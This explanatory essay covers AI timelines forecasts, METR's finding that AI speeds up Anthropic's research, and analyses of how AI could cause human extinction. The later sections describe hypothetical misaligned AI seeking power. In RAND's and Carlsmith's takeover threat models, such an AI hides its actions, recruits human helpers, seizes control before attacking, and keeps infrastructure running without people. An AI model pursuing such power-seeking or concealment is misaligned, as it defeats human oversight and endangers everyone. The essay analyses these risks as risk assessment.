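METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, out of a total increase to 1.9 times. This speedup from AI was much larger than Lifland and colleagues had expected, and they moved their forecasts earlier. METR thought other causes probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation.

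AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, although they can reanalyse the public index scores. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep confidential information from other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence but not what the evidence showed, so METR's main reasons for the 80% guess are secret.

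Three facts about the process are reasons to want a second assessment by someone else, though none suggests that the main figure is wrong. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

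One piece of private evidence did become public. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under a factor of two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

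### What a doubling would mean for researchers

Cotra infers the speedup in software progress from METR's result. If the overall rate of progress has doubled and training computation is growing no faster than before, software must be improving more than twice as fast. By the formula above, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if software accounts for two thirds of progress, and three times as fast if it accounts for half. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

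She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which means the uplift must be the square of the software speedup, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping it going takes more and more labour. She therefore thinks the uplift may now be about ten times. She compares this to putting Anthropic's researchers in a bubble where they live through ten days for every day outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

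The table compares her calculation with the one that starts from code. The last column shows her calculation redone with METR's lower figure of 1.4 and the assumption that AI caused 80% of the increase.

| | Forwards from 8 times as much code (spring 2026) | Back from a doubled pace (October 2026) | Back from a pace of 1.4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 2.8 times | 4–9 times, perhaps 10 by now | 2.2–2.7 times |
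| Software progress | 1.8 times | 2–3 times | 1.5–1.6 times |
| Overall progress due to AI | 1.4–1.5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |

An uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, which Cotra finds surprising. But self-reports like these misled METR's developers, so the match adds little support. The lower figure of 1.4 implies an uplift close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5. Whether Anthropic's researchers now work about 2.5 times or 10 times as fast therefore depends largely on which of METR's estimates is more accurate.

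### Other explanations for the faster pace

Progress may have sped up for reasons that will not last. One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which is central to the reasoning models that Epoch AI linked to the faster progress since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this boost would fade in 2026 or 2027. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's graph, suggests that reinforcement learning may already take up too much of training computation for its share to double again.

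This can explain only part of METR's result. The earlier period in its comparison already includes the first reasoning models, so much of their gain is in the baseline for the 1.9 figure. METR also saw how much computation Anthropic used for each kind of training. Still, Anthropic could have moved computation into reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster, and readers cannot rule that out from the public report. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the best explanation was a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

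A larger model could also have produced a one-time jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that the pace might fall back once computation returned to its usual trend. A one-time jump that saves six months brings every later milestone forward by only six months, but if models keep improving at twice the old rate, they gain another year on the old trend every year.

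The unreleased models help to distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper trend. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The newer internal models rule that out, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who watches only public releases will therefore be late to notice a change of pace. But a jump and a steeper trend could both have happened. dprkay found that the scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before, and guesses that the pace doubled only recently, after being nearer 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

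Benchmark scores may also misrepresent Anthropic's progress. Anthropic may train its models with its own tests in mind, so that scores rise faster than real ability. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined is consistent with this, but it could also mean that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison misleading. Anthropic's models now get nearly full marks on some tests, so the scores may miss part of their recent progress.

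Hiring may also have helped. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them named it as the biggest cause. But Anthropic was already growing quickly before October 2025, so hiring would explain faster progress only if the pace of hiring had increased or the new people were unusually good.

These objections make a figure nearer 1.5 than 2 quite plausible, but that would still be an acceleration. Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain it, because METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. How much of the acceleration is due to AI is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

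Models released in 2027 should help show whether one-off gains or AI caused most of the recent acceleration in scores. If one-off gains were the main cause, scores should return to roughly their old trend that year. If AI was, they should rise even faster as the models improve, unless the cost becomes too high. dprkay reads an OpenAI graph as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier.

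Even if progress only stays at double the old rate, the three-year warning period in the earlier example would shrink to 18 months. However, METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and AI may be improving more slowly at the messier work that an attack on all of humanity would require.

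## How individual forecasters changed their dates, and why

Within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, several well-known forecasters had brought their dates forward, some by years. Their earlier forecasts help show how much of this shift was new. Tracking individuals also avoids a problem with surveys, where the median can move because different people answered.

Records of individual forecasters changing their dates are detailed, but there are few of them, and people mostly publish the striking ones. The reason a forecaster gives for a change may also not be the real one.

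### Kokotajlo and Lifland since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have unusually long published records of forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, mostly in the sense of TED-AI. Some early dates are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, is inferred from the 30% chance he gave on Metaculus that machines would match people by 2040.

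| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median fell from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, though the list gives no reason for the change. Part of the fall may reflect a different milestone, because the 2030 figure was for the point of no return, which could come before AGI. But nine months later his median for AI in general was 2029, so most of the fall seems real. In total, he brought his date forward by about 40 years before ChatGPT was released and by only two more years afterwards, to 2027.

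Lifland started later and moved more gradually. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them, or had joined the field because they already expected AI to arrive early. He moved from 2060 to 2050 after AI did much better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He no longer remembers exactly why he had reached 2038 by January 2024, but he mentions GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 revision.

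In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later years. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 because he thought the gains from pretraining had slowed, and because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him with an argument about the gap between passing benchmarks and automating real programming. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after the team corrected its forecasting model and METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. He then moved to 2035 because of early results from a new forecasting model.

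### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly shortened their estimates in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In May, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He wrote the same week that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that he now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Both men gave ranges rather than medians, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

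Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not share their alarm. He argues that language models lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them larger won't fix this. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that works on a different approach. Yet in October 2024 he had written that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. A date in the early 2030s would be far earlier than 2060, the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) among the researchers surveyed in 2022. LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio less about the date than about whether today's methods will produce human-level AI and how dangerous it would be.

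### *AI 2027* and its updates

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* the following April. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety, and by about 2029 machines do most of the economy's work. If the AI is misaligned, it could attack people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Even this very fast scenario leaves about two years between superintelligence and an attack on humanity.

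The year in the title of AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, but not a confident prediction by the team. His median was already 2028, and other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

When the team published new medians around the end of 2025, several newspapers compared them with the old mode, the single most likely year, and reported a dramatic delay. A typical headline, in the Irish Examiner, was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. Some newspapers also presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's own view. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years.

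The project's later updates mostly concern the date of an automated coder.

| Date of the forecast | Automated coder (median) | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Lifland: 2030, for a somewhat harder milestone | – | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: early 2032 | – | Medians: Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
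| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 | – | Medians about 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027. Lifland: January 2030 | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | – |
| 10 November 2026 | – | All authors: likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, which is more than a third of his total change of roughly a year and a half.

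In August the medians moved only a little earlier, but Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed widely about how late an automated coder might arrive. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo was 90% confident of one by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland distrusts his own models and usually adds time for unknown mistakes in them. In 2025 this led him to forecast 2030 for the coding milestone, rather than the model's date of December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

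The November update came less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that this had happened, which would put the speedup from AI about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways:

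- If models' skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent pace, a SAR arrives between July and September 2027.
- Extending the rise in the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model that match METR's figure gives a median of February 2027. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

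These estimates rely heavily on data from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they said the modelling might contain errors, but probably none that would overturn the conclusion. They assumed no deliberate slowdown, although they want one.

Kokotajlo's forecast is therefore 2027 again, but for a different milestone. From 2022 to early 2025, 2027 was his median for AGI. In November 2026 he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. The team's range for TED-AI was 35–65%, so his AGI median could fall before or after the end of 2027.

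### Greenblatt and Patel reverse direction

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, began 2025 with a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In an August 2025 post for Redwood, he cut these to 15% and 45%. OpenAI had already released GPT-5, but he told a reader in an exchange below the post that the change "isn't mostly from GPT-5". He had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might produce 50% time horizons of eight hours by then, and it hadn't.

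Greenblatt reasoned that full automation by 2029 would probably require AI to succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028. For that to happen, time horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he expected them to double about every 170 days. The latest figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is much closer to the pace he considered unlikely.

He later moved back towards faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he thinks he mainly underestimated AI on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. He had expected its 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seems about 20 times as long. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's.

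Dwarkesh Patel also pushed his dates back in 2025, partly because he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. They could rewrite a transcript or pick out a clip moderately well, but they never learned his preferences as a human editor does. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

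Kokotajlo replied that his only serious disagreement with Patel was about when AI would learn on the job, which he expected by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could do the programming, research would speed up so much that an advance Patel expected in 2032 would arrive within months.

By November 2026 Patel had reached a similar view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come in 2027. His reasons are AI's progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, and the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that poor learning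 makes today's models less productive, but he now expects automated research to produce rapid progress despite it.

### Other changes in November 2026

Paul Christiano's timelines had been getting shorter for some time. In March 2026, he wrote that AI progress was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021 (quoted in Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). He thought that transformative AI arriving in one to four years would fit existing trends. In his November interview with Patel, he said there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

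Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also attributes to Christiano an estimate of a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can. That estimate has no date, whereas his estimate of roughly 10% for a takeover covers only the next year and allows for precautions.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the move towards earlier dates was right, but he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

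### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is still 2040, doesn't think the evidence justifies a high probability of a software intelligence explosion. But he told Patel that he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI does both in 2027, his date for full automation could still be right, because his doubts are mainly about the feedback loop behind such an explosion.

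In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of AI companies and San Francisco amplifies every worry about AI. He says that staff who were already anxious have become more so as they watch thousands of AI agents do useful work. He also recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. That is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence, but it doesn't explain away METR's measurements.

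Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, moved by about a year. In January 2026 he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, and it began to seem plausible to him only around 2029 or 2030. By July, 2027 seemed imaginable and 2028 plausible. He still thought that AI might take until the mid-2030s, and he gave four reasons:

- Nobody knows how many of a researcher's skills AI must have before it can improve itself without help.
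- Today's models may lack something essential, such as original insight or the ability to learn from few examples.
- Training on tasks with checkable answers may not improve AI much at other work.
- A shortage of chips for experiments could limit progress even after AI replaces the researchers.

Businesses that Andon Labs put under AI management provide some evidence for the third worry. The AI running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000. Wiblin points out that most new cafés fail under human managers too. He thinks the AI managers' lack of any long-term strategy is stronger evidence than their losses.

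### Which evidence changed people's minds

In the early 2020s, the main surprise was how much language models improved as developers made them larger. In 2022, this persuaded Cotra and Lifland to bring their dates forward. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then persuaded people who had been following less closely or had expected the improvement to stop. These chatbots could answer questions on almost any subject, but they were still far from being able to do a job. The evidence was a stronger reason to abandon very late dates than to adopt any particular early one.

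The first reasoning models, in September 2024, made it plausible that reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress in 2025. When progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than before, Greenblatt moved his forecast later. Yet Wiblin points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster with those models and kept rising at that rate through late 2025, even though some people watching the trend had become gloomier.

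That mood ended as coding agents became more reliable. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin found no sign that anyone had solved the problems sceptics had identified, such as how to make AI learn on the job. Instead, larger training runs and more reinforcement learning had made agents reliable enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. This is strong evidence about coding, and it weakens the claim that AI must learn as humans do before it can be very useful.

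Solved mathematics problems are harder to interpret. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. Wiblin did not change his forecast, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics and was slightly surprised that it hadn't achieved more. By October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Patel treated mathematics as a preview of what would happen to AI research. His comparison is most convincing for the parts of AI research whose results a computer can check.

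The acceleration METR measured was the main reason the AI Futures Project changed its dates in November. This evidence bears on the dates more directly than the rest because it concerns the feedback loop. It is also the narrowest evidence, since it comes from one assessment of one company.

### Did the forecasts really get shorter?

Some of the shortening comes from easier definitions. Cotra decided in 2022 that AI less capable than she had assumed could be transformative, and the AI Futures Project now emphasises the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a milestone that comes before top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Since August 2026 the project's forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says the project had not been clear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had already made the same assumption. Anyone who used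 to allow for government delays would now give an earlier date even without new evidence.

In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn white-collar work as well as a person. In 2026 he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The second milestone is harder, yet he gave it an earlier date, so the different definitions can't explain the change.

Forecasters influence one another. In 2024 Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035, he thinks at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner, the kind of people whose views he had discounted three years earlier. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Thomas Larsen, a member of the *AI 2027* team, was among those who helped Patel research and write his November essay. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was already shortening his timelines,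 writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that he gave considerable weight to Christiano's word.

The forecasters who moved their dates in November did not reach their views independently. Most had read the same METR report, and several had discussed it with each other. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.4-fold than twofold, they have probably all moved their dates too far. Learning from well-informed people is still sensible, and it doesn't always lead to earlier dates. Greenblatt's influence, for example, led Kokotajlo to a later one.

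The shift in dates looks more widespread than it is because forecasters who haven't changed their minds rarely make headlines or publish posts saying so. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful check because its members answer whether or not they have anything striking to say. Their views had shifted only modestly by spring 2026, but the panel has not yet reported how they reacted to the events of the autumn.

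AI companies' commercial interest in predicting rapid progress is another possible explanation. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explained why he was sceptical in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The forecast period is not quite over, but in October 2026 Anthropic's AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training.

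Company interests explain much less about outside forecasters. The AI Futures Project wants AI companies to pause, as does Christiano, despite his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. People who warn about AI can gain attention from early dates, but Kokotajlo published later ones in 2025 when he thought the evidence supported them. Commercial motives are more likely to affect the data than the forecasts. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that Anthropic, which redacted METR's report, is about to sell shares to the public and so benefits from appearing to accelerate.

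Overreaction is harder to rule out. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who expects next month's news to make them more worried should be more worried now. Kokotajlo's date moved from 2027 to 2030 and back, which looks like overreaction, but a single reversal could also be a reasonable response to progress slowing and then speeding up.

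The size of the November change depends on how much a forecaster trusts METR's measurement. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and thought METR would have an 80% chance of detecting such a speedup. After METR reported one, the forecaster should raise the 4% to 25% if METR would report a speedup 10% of the time when there was none, or to 63% if it would do so only 2% of the time. These error rates are invented. Mowshowitz objects instead that people should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were progressing. Someone who had done so would have started well above 4% and needed a smaller correction.

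Even when the same people forecast roughly the same milestone, their dates have changed greatly over several years. Between 2018 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2070 to 2028, and between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031. Easier definitions and a change of respondents can explain at most a small part of these shifts. However, the two men influenced each other.

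The changes in Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts between April 2025 and August 2026 mostly cancelled out. Lifland gave 2030 for a superhuman coder in April 2025 and January 2030 for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, in August 2026. Kokotajlo gave early 2028 for a superhuman coder in June 2025 and later gave November 2027 for an automated coder. Much of the apparent shortening in early 2026 was a return to their earlier dates.

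Lifland's November forecast was a new position for him. In August his median for an automated coder was 2030, but by November he thought a SAR, which is harder to build, would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's AGI date is close to the one he held in December 2022, when he expected AGI in about five years, four of which have now passed.

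## What AI would need in order to cause human extinction

An attack on all of humanity would involve laboratories, factories, weapons and human helpers, which forecasts of AI's skill at mental work leave out. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that a company will fully automate AI research in 2027, but the resulting AI might still be unable to kill everyone. The researchers who have studied these requirements disagree about how much a very capable AI would need besides its intelligence.

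### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes their study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. The collapse of civilisation did not count as extinction. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

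A RAND report, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. It found "no plausible way" for AI to do so with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. AI might still help start a nuclear war, for instance by deceiving leaders with false data.

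RAND found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that AI could help spread them around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would then have to reach them. RAND could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

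Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if someone produced them on an industrial scale and evaded international monitoring. RAND concluded that this scenario was a true extinction threat and might refute its hypothesis. It was unclear what AI would add, because the gases would be just as deadly if people made them without its help.

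An attacker could also combine methods, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. And a small surviving population would be more likely to die out in the next natural disaster.

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
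- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Finally, the AI would need to keep power stations and data centres running without people. Otherwise, if most people died, these would soon stop, and the AI would stop with them while some people were still alive. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI delays its attack for this reason.

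AI would need less ability to assist with mass murder than to carry it out alone, because a human attacker could supply the goal and some of the physical help. But to cause extinction, someone or something would still have to reach isolated survivors after the attacker's society had collapsed. Misuse of fairly weak AI is therefore much more likely to kill a great many people than to kill everyone.

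### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argued that an AI could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

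A reader defended RAND's narrow scope because the study was about methods of killing everyone, and said critics should describe a strategy that RAND had missed. The Rotterdam figure also understates what a conquest takes. When Germany threatened further bombing, its army had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would also need forces of its own, or people willing to fight for it.

Still, killing everyone would be much easier for an AI that had already taken over, and the hard part would be the takeover. In RAND's pathogen scenario, the attacker has to find the last survivors while the infrastructure it depends on is failing. An AI that already governed could keep that infrastructure running and would control people's food, communications and movements.

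AI might not need to aim for human extinction to cause it. RAND says that none of its three routes would lead to extinction unless someone intended it, which seems right while people run most of the world's industry. But an AI in charge of that industry could pursue some other goal without regard for whether the air, water and climate remained fit for humans.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI takes power from humanity by 2070. He considered AI that makes plans and carries them out, understands what it could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

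| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of this AI seeks power and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
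| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that multiplying many steps can mislead, partly because some catastrophes could skip a step. People may also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and they rarely give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the product.

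Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability mainly affect the first step of the calculation. If that step were certain, the result would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%, although AI reaching that level early could also make the later steps more likely.

The fifth step, defeating everybody, comes closest to the extinction-level threshold. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of it. Carlsmith points out that success depends on the AI's ability and on the opposition it faces. An AI that could break into any computer of 2021 might fail against the defences of 2035, built with AI's help. It might also need money, chips and laboratories, and large projects are hard to hide.

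Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans, just as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in some countries. Carlsmith doubts that people can rely on such responses. More capable AI would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so warnings might become rarer as the danger grew. Companies might also fix the visible behaviour without fixing its cause, or carry on because their competitors do. Even an early warning may not lead to a solution, as with climate change, which the world still has not solved although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

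His result covers any existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of human power that people survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports other people's estimates of "doom", which run up to 99.99% and differ in whether doom means extinction.

### Methods nobody has thought of

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think the outcome of a conflict with superintelligence is much easier to predict. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that sufficiently smart AI would develop goals that conflict with ours and would then win easily, and they give one example of how it could kill everyone. *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary, notes that their claim, like the one in MIRI's *The Problem*, applies only to AI built with roughly current techniques.

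On this view, ruling out known methods cannot show that people are safe, because a superintelligence could find a method that nobody has thought of. Someone listing ways to destroy a city in 1800 would not have included nuclear weapons. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without predicting the moves.

But both chess players start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster with only a king and a pawn would probably lose to a careful beginner with a full set. An AI starts without factories or an army, and has to build them or get them from people. A new method would also have to obey the laws of physics, and developing it might take experiments that can't be hurried. Carlsmith warns against both confidently ruling out unforeseen methods and assuming that AI will have every ability that physics allows.

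According to a Lawfare review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. The second matters most here. The argument about unknown methods becomes stronger the further AI is ahead of people. RAND's failure to find an easy route is fairly reassuring about an AI as capable as a good human scientist, but it is much weaker evidence about one far better than all scientists together.

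### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI might not have to be smarter than people at all, because there could be so many copies of it. He considers a model that can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer. Using figures based on Cotra's biological anchors, he assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power for one training run would then be enough for:

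10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train the AI. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations reached human level and took as much computing power to run as Karnofsky assumes, the same calculation would give about 32,000 copies, the workforce of a large company. More efficient training could therefore bring human-level AI sooner but with fewer copies at first. The number could still grow quickly, because AI companies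 have far more computing power than a single training run uses.

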